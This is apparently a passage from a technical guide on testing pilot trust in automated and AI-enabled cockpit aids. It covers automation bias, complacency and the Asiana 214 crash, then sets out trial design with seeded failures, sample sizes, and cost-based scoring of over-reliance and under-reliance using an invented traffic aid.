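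The two sides also disagree about what counts as a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), by Skraaning and Jamieson, argues that a definition of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad, and uses three aviation events to challenge a narrow one. A trial that introduces only breakdowns would miss cases where the automation works as designed but the crew expects it to do something else.

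### A wrong mental model: Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was good and the crew were making a visual approach.

The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that would normally help it descend. Because the crew had set a higher altitude for a possible missed approach, the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, into a "hold" mode that no longer controlled speed. The pilot believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft at the selected 137 knots. The speed fell to about 103 knots before the crash, and the crew tried to abort the landing too late.

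The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the crew had mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, monitored airspeed inadequately and delayed the go-around. It attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Its list of contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not described adequately.

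The autothrottle had not broken, and the pilot's general trust in it was reasonable because it does control speed in most circumstances. But the pilot lacked boundary awareness. A tester could have exposed this gap on the ground by asking what the autothrottle would do after that sequence of actions, but not by asking about overall trust. In flight, the signs were that nobody acted on a change of mode and that the crew, concentrating on the descent, did not correct the falling airspeed.

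AI-enabled systems can lead to the same mistake when they share a task with the pilot. A pilot who takes back steering from an agent may assume that it is still managing speed or watching for traffic. Testers should measure how quickly pilots take over and check which functions they think the agent still controls after a partial handover.

### Whether the patterns hold for learned systems

None of the experiments described so far used a learned system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about the aviation evidence, but says researchers have also found automation bias with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. It adds that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

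The choice of participants also affects how much automation bias a study finds. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found a much weaker effect. Experiments with the general public may therefore overstate automation bias in professional pilots, although the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine were also experts.

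Some military evidence comes from a survey experiment, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. They then usually received advice and could change their answer. The survey attributed the advice to an AI or a human analyst, but no working AI was involved.

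Across all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. For wrong advice alone, the researchers' adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so academy training is only one possible explanation for the gap.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. The cadets' figure probably overstates distrust. The analysis covers 516 trials, close to the 519 expected if it included every easier trial with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 44%). If so, it counts cadets as rejecting the advice even when they answered correctly at the start, received matching advice and kept their answer.

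Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. The description did not predict the quality of the advice, because whether the advice was correct was randomised, but Kahn and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of better calibration. A squadron told that an aid "passed flight test" could respond to that label in the same way, even in conditions the test never covered.

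People who use language models can rely on them too little or too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an experiment outside aviation, people answered questions with help from a language model and rated their trust in it. Under-reliance was 65.1% when their trust was below 5, and over-reliance was 56.4% when it was above 8. The likely error depended on the user's trust at the time, so a single average for the group would not have described either error well.

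Researchers working closer to the cockpit have studied different questions. *LeRAAT* (2025) presents a language-model adviser for pilots and gives preliminary findings from professionals on whether its recommendations were relevant. That is a sensible first step, but judging advice relevant does not show that a pilot would notice when it is wrong. Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator study did include bad advice, but its ratings could not show how quickly participants' trust adjusted to it.

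The best recent evidence on air traffic controllers comes from observing them at work. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), based on observations and interviews with British controllers and trainees, describes how they adjust their trust locally through accumulated and shared experience. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) similarly finds that controllers continuously assess colleagues, institutions and tools. Both studies describe today's control rooms, where learned agents have mostly only been proposed. They give a reason to expect controllers to notice an unreliable agent, provided the agent leaves them enough involvement and spare time to judge it.

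Automation bias therefore seems to carry over to learned systems, though its strength varies a good deal. The evidence that complacency carries over is more indirect, because ten quick judgements about aircraft shapes can't show a decline that takes 20 minutes to develop. But complacency depends on how people divide their attention, so there is little reason to think it disappears when software learns its behaviour from data. The first failure of a learned system may also be harder to catch, since these systems can fail abruptly in conditions that look ordinary.

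### How under-reliance develops

False alarms are a common reason pilots ignore or switch off a system. Designers often underestimate how many there will be because they overlook how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose a version of the invented traffic aid detects 95% of conflicts and gives a false warning in 2% of harmless encounters. If one encounter in 200 is a conflict, 10,000 encounters will include 50 conflicts and 9,950 harmless ones. The aid will give about 48 correct warnings and 199 false ones.

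The aid is right in 98% of encounters, but only about one warning in five is correct, so it is sensible for a pilot to learn to look outside before turning. A pilot who stops looking at all is under-relying on the aid, because a conflict is about 40 times as likely after a warning as before it. Testers can tell these pilots apart by recording what they do in the seconds after a warning.

A pilot's early experience with an aid can matter as much as the aid's long-run reliability. A pilot who receives three false warnings on the first sortie may switch the aid off and never see the next 100 correct ones. Over-reliance tends to correct itself when the pilot sees the system fail, though the failure may do harm. Under-reliance can last indefinitely because the pilot no longer gathers evidence about the aid. Its sign is that the pilot uses the aid less after an early error and doesn't return to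 it as its record improves.

Distrust can also spread from one aid to another. In experiments by the psychologist Stephen Rice and colleagues, people who monitored several instruments, each with its own aid, trusted the reliable aids less when another was unreliable. In Lee and See's terms, this is low functional specificity. If the invented traffic aid shares a display and a warning tone with a terrain alert, its false warnings could make pilots slower to respond to terrain. A trial that records only how pilots respond to the traffic aid would not detect this delay.

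Under-reliance can be as deadly as over-reliance. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

### Is complacency a fair label?

Some researchers object that "complacency" is a judgement people make after an accident. If a system has worked for 1,000 hours, rarely checking it may be the best use of a pilot's time. Of two pilots with the same habits, only the one who happens to be looking elsewhere when the system fails is called complacent. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study accidents, have criticised the term as a folk explanation that renames the error without explaining it.

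The usual definition is open to this criticism. A review by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, quotes a version that refers to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Applying it requires first deciding how much checking would have been justified.

The psychologist Neville Moray accepted the objection and proposed a remedy: call operators complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would. In simple cases, testers can calculate that rate. Suppose the display of the invented traffic aid sometimes freezes without warning and stays frozen until the pilot checks it. Let c be the cost of one check, λ the number of freezes per hour, k the cost of each hour flown with an unnoticed freeze, and T the time between checks. A freeze will last T/2 on average before the next check, so the total cost per hour is:

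c/T + λkT/2

The first term falls as checks become less frequent, and the second rises. The total is lowest when T = √(2c/λk).

Suppose each check takes two seconds away from looking outside, and the display freezes once in 50 flight hours. The testers judge that each minute with an unnoticed freeze does as much harm as losing two minutes of lookout, so k is 7,200 seconds per hour. The best interval between checks is then √(4 / 144) hours, or ten minutes. A pilot who checks that often will still fly for five minutes, on average, before noticing a freeze, and an accident during those minutes would not be evidence of complacency. Checking every 40 minutes does about twice as much total harm, counting both lost lookout and unnoticed freezes, and a pilot who does so is complacent.

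The answer depends on k, which is a judgement, and on the assumption that a check always reveals the fault. Some people look directly at contradictory information and don't take it in, so a good checking rate does not prove good monitoring. The rational defence also fits the 1993 experiment badly, because people whose automated routine was constantly poor had good reason to keep checking it.

The calculation also helps testers choose a remedy. If a pilot believes the display freezes only once in 5,000 hours, the best checking interval under that belief is 100 minutes, so checking every 40 minutes seems cautious to the pilot. The remedy is to tell that pilot the correct failure rate. A pilot who knows the correct rate and still checks only every 40 minutes may instead need a lighter workload or an alert when the display freezes.

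## Designing a trial that can reveal misplaced trust

Test plans usually require crews to use the system under test. The Pentagon's human systems integration framework identifies this as a flaw, because testers can't observe whether pilots would choose to rely on the system. Under such a plan, a pilot who thinks the hypothetical traffic aid is useless will leave it switched on, just like one who believes everything it shows.

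A trial can also hide over-reliance by keeping pilots unusually alert, or create it artificially by leaving them no time to check the system.

### Giving pilots a real choice

The trial should let pilots decline the system and still have a workable way to do the task. A pilot with the invented aid might switch it off, look outside and listen to a controller. This alternative has to be good enough that a sensible pilot might prefer it. If there is no controller on the radio and the pilot is busy, leaving the aid on is weak evidence of trust. The pilot also needs enough other tasks that checking every warning would take time away from them.

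Letting pilots choose when to use the system loses some data. If a pilot switches it off after ten minutes, testers can't see how that pilot would have responded to later warnings. Most programmes also need runs in which every pilot uses the system, to find out whether it helps with the mission. The simplest solution is to fly both kinds of run and report them separately.

When a pilot switches the aid off, testers should keep it running in the background and log what it would have shown. Otherwise, pilots' choices about when to use the aid will distort its measured reliability. The invented aid would be right in about 190 of 200 encounters in clear air and 60 of 100 in haze, or 83% overall. If pilots sensibly switched it off for 60 of the haze encounters, it would be right in about 24 of the remaining 40. Its measured reliability would then rise to 214 out of 240, or 89%, only because pilots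 had used it less in haze.

The trial should also give pilots the same choice they will have in service. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a drone and a ground vehicle crossing a minefield, using computer models in place of human operators. In one arrangement, the modelled human had to approve the AI's decisions. In another, the human could veto a route but didn't have to act. Changing only the arrangement significantly changed the results, even though the AI's technical performance stayed the same. Results for the human-AI teams did not always fall between those for a human alone and an AI alone.

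The simulation had no human participants, so the sizes of these effects depend on modelling assumptions, such as how sharply a simulated operator loses trust after hitting a mine. But its results are a good reason not to test a version that asks for approval and then field one that acts unless the pilot objects.

### Choosing the pilots

Testers should draw participants at random from the squadrons that will receive the system. Volunteers are easier to recruit, but they probably like AI more than their colleagues do. Test pilots and engineers can help rehearse the trial and find faults in it, but testers should leave their results out of the analysis.

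A random draw from the squadrons will include both junior pilots and instructors, but experience in the aircraft is different from experience with the aid. To study the latter, testers could compare ten new users with ten who have used the aid for months, though groups this small can reveal only very large differences. If eight of the ten new users and five of the ten experienced users followed a false warning, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 35% of the time.

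With 20 pilots available, it is better to test them all as new users and again after three months of using the aid. Testers can then compare each pilot's later results with their earlier ones, so stable differences between pilots matter much less.

Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* (2021) describes a study that measured this tendency with a 20-item questionnaire, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, and divided participants into high and low scorers at the median. If a trial has two versions, testers can use such scores to balance the groups, but they shouldn't exclude anyone on that basis, because the squadrons will contain both kinds of pilot.

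### What pilots know beforehand

Testers can tell pilots nothing about the aid's reliability, give them exact figures for each condition, or give them the training that squadrons will receive.

A trial can measure the effect of performance figures by giving them to only some of the participants. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* used this design for a mine-detection aid, with one informed group and one uninformed group. An operational trial has a different purpose, and its pilots are best given the training planned for service. Giving them exact figures could hide a weakness in that training. Giving them too little information could exaggerate over-reliance, since *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which complacency with highly reliable systems was more likely when users had no explanation of the aid's behaviour.

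Testers should script the briefing and have someone outside the development team deliver it. An instructor's remark that the aid "did well in development" could sway pilots, similar to how a description of the adviser's testing swayed cadets in the study by Kahn and colleagues.

### Workload and length of exposure

Each session should last well over 20 minutes and include other tasks, because Parasuraman and colleagues found that complacency takes time to develop and depends on competing demands.

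The other tasks should resemble those on an ordinary sortie, such as navigating, managing fuel and talking to a controller. Testers can use recordings of routine flights to set a realistic workload. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomy recommends measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue. If pilots will sometimes use the aid when overloaded, testers should study its use under overload in a separate session.

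Longer exposure doesn't necessarily make a trial more realistic. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, point out that studies of AI advice typically give people long series of decisions, which may itself make them complacent. An airline pilot rarely has to choose where to divert, and makes that choice once rather than in a series. A traffic aid gives repeated advice, so a trial can reasonably include repeated encounters, but they should come at irregular intervals with ordinary flying in between.

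### Making seeded failures realistic

A seeded failure is a wrong output that testers deliberately place in a trial to see whether operators catch it. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* describes an early example, a 1977 experiment by Gai and Curry in which two pilots flew fully automated approaches in a simulator and the researchers introduced errors into the glide-slope or airspeed indicators.

The best source of seeded failures is the system's own record of errors. If the invented aid tends to mistake the edge of a cloud for an aircraft, testers should plant a false warning at a cloud's edge, with the same symbol, sound and timing as a real error. A warning about an aircraft moving at an impossible speed would test only whether pilots notice obvious errors. Some failures should develop gradually, such as a displayed position that drifts away from the aircraft's real position. According to research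 that MITRE reviews, stress from workload harms people's thinking more when a failure is continuous than when it is sudden.

Every seeded failure must leave the pilot a fair chance of catching it. In the student experiment that Aviation Today described, the flight instruments contradicted the false prompts, so following one was clearly an error. If thick haze hides both the traffic and the horizon, and the controller is silent, a pilot who trusts the aid is using the best evidence available. Testers can check whether pilots have a fair chance of catching a failure by giving the same scene to pilots who don't have the aid.

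Trial designers should also decide how many of the system's failures will be false warnings and how many will be missed traffic, since people may respond differently to each. The mine-detection study varied this mix while keeping the aid right in 83 of every 100 trials. In every 100 trials, one version gave 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines, while the other gave 12 false alarms and missed 5. If the researchers had only added false alarms, they couldn't have separated the effect of error type from the effect of lower reliability.

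Pilots may also guess that a failure is coming when a test conductor goes quiet or starts taking notes. A computer should therefore schedule the failures, and the people talking to the pilot shouldn't know the schedule. In flight, the safety pilot does need to know it, and may give a failure away by glancing at the display.

### How often failures should occur

Frequent seeded failures produce plenty of data, but they make pilots more vigilant than they would be in service, so a trial that preserves normal behaviour must keep failures rare and will yield little data.

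Research on visual search shows that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that this happens in medical imaging and baggage screening as well as in the laboratory. The effect tends to be larger when targets are extremely rare. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, participants missed fewer targets when a camera was recording them, but the frequency of targets had a much larger effect (0.62, compared with 0.04 for the camera, on a scale from 0 to 1). Testers should therefore worry more about the number of failures in a trial than about the cockpit camera.

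No trial can reproduce the in-service failure rate of a very reliable system. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes operators who trust a system too much because it fails only once in 10 million hours. If 20 pilots each flew such a system for five hours, the chance of seeing even one failure would be about 1 in 100,000. Testers therefore have to introduce a failure deliberately, which makes the system seem far less reliable than it is.

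The invented aid fails much more often, but seeding failures still makes it look less reliable than its true 95%. One wrong output in ten clear-air encounters makes it look 90% reliable, and three make it look 70% reliable. Showing a pilot three failures at the true rate takes 60 encounters, or five hours at one encounter every five minutes.

The order of the sessions can ease this conflict. Each pilot first flies a long session with a single failure near the end, after the pilot has had time to settle. This session measures the response to a first failure. Sessions with frequent failures come later, and testers should report those results separately, as the behaviour of pilots who already expect errors.

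### Changing reliability partway through

To separate calibrated trust from blind faith, testers have to change the aid's reliability and see whether pilots' beliefs and actions follow.

When a flight moves from clear air into haze, pilots can see the change, so a pilot who starts checking the aid more may be showing boundary awareness learned in the classroom. In a harder test, testers secretly make the aid less reliable, as a dirty lens or a faulty update might, while the visible conditions stay the same. Pilots can then learn of the change only from the aid's errors.

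The change in reliability must be large enough for an attentive pilot to notice. If the invented aid stays 95% reliable, the chance of four or more errors in 20 encounters is about 2%. If its reliability falls to 60%, the chance is 98%, so a pilot who counts errors would almost certainly notice. If it falls only to 85%, the chance is 35%, and a pilot whose trust doesn't change may not have seen enough errors.

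Suppose a pilot sees the aid get 19 of 20 outputs right, and then 12 of the next 20. Testers then ask how many of the next 20 will be right. A pilot with blind faith still says 19, while one who has noticed the change says about 12. But a pilot who treats all 40 outputs as one record, with 31 right, says 15 or 16. That pilot is also responding to the evidence, so a modest fall isn't a sign of blind faith. Testers can ask again after more outputs at the lower reliability, when a responsive pilot's answer should have fallen further.

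To adjust their trust, pilots also need to find out whether each output was right. If they turn away from a false warning and never learn that no other aircraft was there, they have no reason to trust the system less. Testers should provide only the feedback that pilots would get in service. If that is too little for pilots to adjust their trust, the display or the debriefing after each sortie needs to change.

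Secret changes to a system's reliability belong at the end of a trial, because varying reliability from the start may prevent the complacency testers are looking for. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, varying reliability largely prevented complacency.

### Simulator or aircraft

In a simulator, testers can let a pilot follow bad advice all the way to a collision. They can also give every pilot the same haze and failures, and run many more encounters than they could in flight. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomy notes that tests in which a human approves or supervises the system's actions often need a simulated or controlled setting.

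The main weakness of testing trust in a simulator is that the pilots are in no real danger. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests with a two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. During take-off and landing, the test pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the automation. When the aircraft was shaken to measure its stability, the pilots accepted larger and faster movements if they were flying than if the automation was, although they knew the automation had finer control. They might not have reacted in either way in a simulator without strong motion or real danger.

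This evidence comes from two pilots and three engineers, who rated their trust afterwards while reviewing recordings. It justifies including some real flying in a trial, but it can't show how far off simulator results will be.

Flight trials introduce their own distortion because a safety pilot is usually aboard to prevent accidents. A pilot who knows that the safety pilot is watching for traffic may look outside less, so some of what looks like over-reliance on the aid would be reliance on the safety pilot. A cautious safety pilot may also intervene before the pilot being tested has had time to respond. Testers should agree on a minimum separation at which the safety pilot takes over, and record every takeover as an unfinished response. They can estimate the effect of the safety pilot's presence by running matching simulator sessions with and without one.

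Runtime assurance creates the same problem. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomy, it permits more aggressive exploratory testing, but pilots who know about it may also become bolder. If the service aircraft won't have this protection, testers should interpret bold behaviour in the trial cautiously.

Some useful trials fall between a simulator and a full flight test. Smith and Schnell, in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, measured trust, gaze and workload during real combat manoeuvres in which control by autonomous agents was only simulated. With the invented aid, testers can plant a false warning in flight with no other aircraft nearby. A missed conflict requires a second aircraft, so most missed conflicts are better staged in the simulator.

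Any failure seeded in flight needs its own safety review. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomy describes a team that used System-Theoretic Process Analysis before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The method looks for unsafe actions and interactions as well as broken parts. The aircraft had already been through the required safety processes, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. The team found, for example, that some handovers between human and autonomy were ambiguous, and a seeded failure could cause confusion at those points.

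After simulation and flight trials, testers can also collect data from systems in service. *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a 2021 workshop report from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, lists passive data collection from fielded systems among the ways to match a test to real use, along with field exercises and simulation. Passive collection doesn't disturb the operator, and over thousands of hours it may capture the rare failures that a trial can't. But testers need an independent way to establish whether each output was right.

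### Consent and debriefing

Pilots can't give fully informed consent if testers conceal failures from them. Testers can limit this problem by telling pilots, before they consent, that the aid's outputs may be wrong and that testers may alter some of them, without saying when, how often or in which session. Even this warning may make pilots more alert, so it is best to give it some days before the first flight, along with the trial's other risks.

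The organisation's ethics officials decide whether an operational test counts as research on human subjects, and testers should ask them before recruiting anyone. US federal rules allow a review board to approve withholding some information from participants if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal, the research couldn't practicably be done otherwise, and participants' rights and welfare don't suffer. Hiding a planned failure from pilots may qualify in a simulator, but almost certainly wouldn't in flight if the failure could put two aircraft close together.

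Military pilots should be able to refuse to take part without their commander knowing, and their individual results should stay out of their performance reports. Otherwise they may consent because they feel they must, then check everything because they think someone is grading them. In flight, everyone needs an agreed phrase that means a problem is real and the test has stopped.

After the last session with seeded failures, testers should tell each pilot which outputs they altered and what the aid's real record is. Otherwise, a pilot who has just watched it fail eight times in 20 encounters could return to the squadron distrusting the aid and switch it off, even though it is usually right. Pilots in the same squadron talk to each other, so testers should schedule their sessions close together and ask them not to share details until everyone has finished.

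### How many pilots and failures

Over-reliance can show up only when the aid is wrong. Suppose 20 pilots each fly 15 encounters with the invented aid, 10 in clear air and 5 in haze. At the aid's real error rates, about 10 of the 200 clear-air outputs and 40 of the 100 haze outputs will be wrong, so only about 50 of the 300 encounters can reveal over-reliance.

If pilots accept 8 of the 10 wrong outputs in clear air, the estimate of over-reliance is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 94%, so pilots could be accepting anywhere from half of the aid's errors to nearly all of them. Each pilot also has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no errors in ten clear-air encounters, so about 12 of the 20 pilots would provide no information about over-reliance in clear air.

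The interval is wider still because encounters are grouped by pilot, and a pilot who accepts one wrong output is more likely to accept the next. The design effect introduced for sorties, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, applies here too, with m as the number of wrong outputs per pilot and ρ as the correlation between one pilot's responses. If ρ is 0.3, the clear-air interval widens only slightly, to about 47–95%, because few pilots see more than one error. Grouping widens the interval more when testers seed several failures per pilot.

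The next table shows the benefit of larger trials. It assumes that the correlation stays the same and that pilots accept 80% of wrong outputs. In the plans with seeded failures, testers script every output in a simulator and include enough correct ones to keep the aid 95% reliable.

| Clear-air plan | Encounters per pilot | Wrong outputs in total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pilots, aid's own errors | 10 | About 10 | 47% to 95% |
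| 40 pilots, aid's own errors | 10 | About 20 | 57% to 92% |
| 20 pilots, one seeded failure each | 20 | 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 pilots, one seeded failure each | 20 | 40 | 65% to 90% |
| 20 pilots, three seeded failures each | 60 | 60 | 65% to 90% |
| 20 pilots, five seeded failures each | 100 | 100 | 66% to 89% |

Forty pilots who see one failure each give about as much information as 20 who see three each, and they need 800 encounters instead of 1,200. They also provide 40 first failures instead of 20. Testers gain very little beyond three failures per pilot. Twenty pilots can never provide more information than 20 / 0.3, or about 67, independent responses, however many failures each pilot sees. If more pilots are available, recruiting them is usually better than adding failures.

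A programme that sets a limit on over-reliance can use it to calculate how many pilots to test. If 20 pilots each see one seeded failure and none accepts it, testers can be 95% confident only that the true acceptance rate is below about 14%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, they would need to test 59 pilots and find that none accepts the failure.

In haze, the aid makes enough errors of its own to estimate how often pilots accept wrong outputs. If they accept 20 of the 40 wrong outputs there, the interval is about 35% to 65%, or 32% to 68% after allowing for grouping. Testers can therefore use their seeded failures in clear air.

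Testers also need fewer encounters to measure trust from pilots' estimates of reliability than from their actions, because every pilot can give an estimate whether or not the aid has just failed. Suppose 20 pilots estimate how many of the next 20 outputs will be right, before and after a change they aren't told about, and the differences between their two estimates have a standard deviation of 4. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference then extends about 1.9 outputs either side, which is narrow enough to detect an average fall of three.

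### A test matrix for the invented traffic aid

This plan uses 20 squadron pilots who are new to the aid and have completed its standard training. They have a normal workload throughout and may switch the aid off whenever it is available. After each session, they estimate how many of the aid's next 20 outputs will be correct under each condition. The first four sessions run in order over about two weeks.

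| Session | Setting | Encounters per pilot | Wrong outputs per pilot | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No aid | Simulator, 50 minutes | 10 in clear air | None, as the aid is unavailable | How well each pilot finds traffic unaided |
| 2. Steady aid | Simulator, 100 minutes | 20 in clear air | 1 seeded failure, between encounters 16 and 20; half the pilots get a false warning and half get missed traffic | Complacency and the response to a first failure |
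| 3. Live flight | Aircraft with a safety pilot, three sorties | 10 in clear air, 5 in haze | The aid's own errors: on average 0.5 in clear air and 2 in haze | Reliance in haze, and whether simulator behaviour carries over when the danger is real |
| 4. Secret change | Simulator, 100 minutes, then a full debriefing | 20 in clear air | 8 seeded failures | Whether trust follows the evidence or shows blind faith |
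| 5. Return | Simulator, 100 minutes, after three months' use, plus logs from ordinary flights | 20 in clear air | 1 seeded failure, at any point | How experience with the aid has changed reliance, in pilots who now know that testers plant failures |

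## Scoring the match between reliance and reliability

Suppose the 20 pilots have finished the live flights with the invented traffic aid, and had 200 encounters in clear air and 100 in haze. For each encounter, testers know whether the aid's output was right and whether the pilot relied on it. The output can be a warning or silence, and a pilot rejects it by setting it aside and checking for traffic another way.

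### The four-cell table

Each encounter falls into one of four cells. These are the invented results:

| Condition | Right, relied on | Right, rejected | Wrong, relied on | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 162 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| Haze | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Both together | 212 | 38 | 38 | 12 |

Two rates summarise the errors:

Over-reliance rate = wrong outputs relied on / all wrong outputs

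Under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

The over-reliance rate is 8/10 (80%) in clear air and 30/40 (75%) in haze. The under-reliance rate is 28/190 (15%) in clear air and 10/60 (17%) in haze. Dividing the 38 wrong outputs that pilots relied on by all 300 encounters, rather than by the 50 wrong outputs, would give 13%. That figure would fall if the aid improved, even if pilots kept accepting the same share of its errors.

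Comparing averages would miss the problem. Pilots relied on 250 of the 300 outputs, and 250 outputs were right, so reliance and reliability are both 83%. But in clear air pilots relied on 85% of outputs when 95% were right, which is 10 percentage points too little, and in haze they relied on 80% when 60% were right, which is 20 points too much. They acted on 38 of the aid's 50 errors. Whenever the two totals match, the number of wrong outputs pilots relied on must equal the number of right outputs they rejected, here 38 of each. Matching totals therefore don't show how many of these mistakes pilots made.

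Testers should also split the wrong outputs by type. Suppose the 40 errors in haze were 25 false warnings and 15 failures to warn of real traffic, and that pilots followed 15 of the false warnings and trusted the system all 15 times it failed to warn. The over-reliance rate of 75% would then combine 60% for false warnings with 100% for missed ones. Human factors researchers often call following a warning "compliance" and keep "reliance" for trusting the system when it gives no warning. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) examines how an aid's bias towards one kind of error affects people in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task.

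Combining over-reliance and under-reliance into one score can make greater acceptance look like better judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing how an AI presented its advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance. People followed correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%), but they were no better at overriding wrong advice (37.7%, compared with 40.0%).

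### Why matching the rates is the wrong target

A target rate of reliance, such as 95% of outputs in clear air and 60% in haze, does not specify which outputs pilots should rely on. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between two options in which an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its recommendations. Between 40% and 100% of the final decisions are right, depending on which recommendations the person rejects. A person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones will make the right decision 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, compared with 70% if they followed the AI every time.

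People tend to respond to alarms about as often as they expect the alarms to be true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding manual task while cockpit alarms sounded. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students followed this pattern, and the other 10% responded to all or none. If 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, responding to a random 75% is correct 62.5% of the time, while responding to all of them is correct 75% of the time.

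The better policy depends on what each error costs. Let p be the chance that an output is right, A the cost of relying on a wrong output, and B the cost of rejecting a right one. Relying has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and rejecting has an expected cost of pB. Relying is therefore cheaper when:

p > A / (A + B)

Suppose relying on a wrong output from the invented aid does 9 units of harm, because the pilot may turn towards danger or miss traffic, and rejecting a right output does 1 unit, because the pilot spends time checking. Relying is then the better choice only when the chance of the output being right exceeds 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. If pilots know only whether the air is clear or hazy, they should always rely on the aid in clear air and never in haze.

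| Policy | Cost in clear air | Cost in haze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the pilots did | 100 | 280 | 380 |
| Always rely | 90 | 360 | 450 |
| Never rely | 190 | 60 | 250 |
| Rely at random on 95% in clear air and 60% in haze | 95 | 240 | 335 |
| Always rely in clear air, never in haze | 90 | 60 | 150 |

Perfect matching within each condition results in more than twice the loss of the best policy. The pilots did even worse, and by this measure they would have done better to ignore the aid.

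The best policy does not depend on treating a wrong reliance as exactly nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, a ratio testers may struggle to justify. Never relying in haze is best if the ratio is above 1.5 (60/40), and always relying in clear air is best if it is below 19 (190/10), so any ratio between those limits gives the same policy.

A pilot who follows the best policy, always relying on the system in clear air and never in haze, has an over-reliance rate of 100% in clear air and an under-reliance rate of 100% in haze. This shows a weakness in the common definition of appropriate reliance, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives as agreeing with an AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) objects that scoring people by outcomes ignores how little they could know when they decided. If a clear-air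 error had no visible sign, the pilot who followed it made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. The error rates still describe what happened, but to judge whether the pilot should have acted differently, testers also need to know the consequences of each kind of error and the cues the pilot had.

### When pilots have information of their own

Pilots can usually look outside, listen to a controller or notice that the aid's output makes no sense. Suppose a supporting cue, such as a controller's call that fits the output, accompanies 70% of the invented aid's right outputs and 5% of its wrong ones. In haze, the cue would accompany 42 of the 60 right outputs and 2 of the 40 wrong ones. Outputs with the cue would be right 95% of the time (42 of 44), and those without it 32% of the time (18 of 56).

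The best policy in haze is now to rely on outputs with the cue and reject the rest, which lowers the expected loss from 60 to 2 × 9 + 18 = 36. In clear air, outputs without the cue are right only about 86% of the time, so the pilot should reject those too, which lowers the expected loss from 90 to 61.5. Under this policy, pilots would rely on 44% of outputs in haze and 67% in clear air. Both figures are below the aid's reliability, so a tester who compared reliance with reliability would wrongly report severe under-reliance in both conditions.

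What pilots should do therefore depends on the aid combined with their other information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it could reduce expected loss if a person used it as well as possible. By that definition, an aid should be judged by the joint value of its output and the person's own information. A more accurate version of the invented aid might add little if it improves only on traffic that pilots can already see. Pilots may also give too much weight to agreement between their eyes and the camera when the same haze impairs both.

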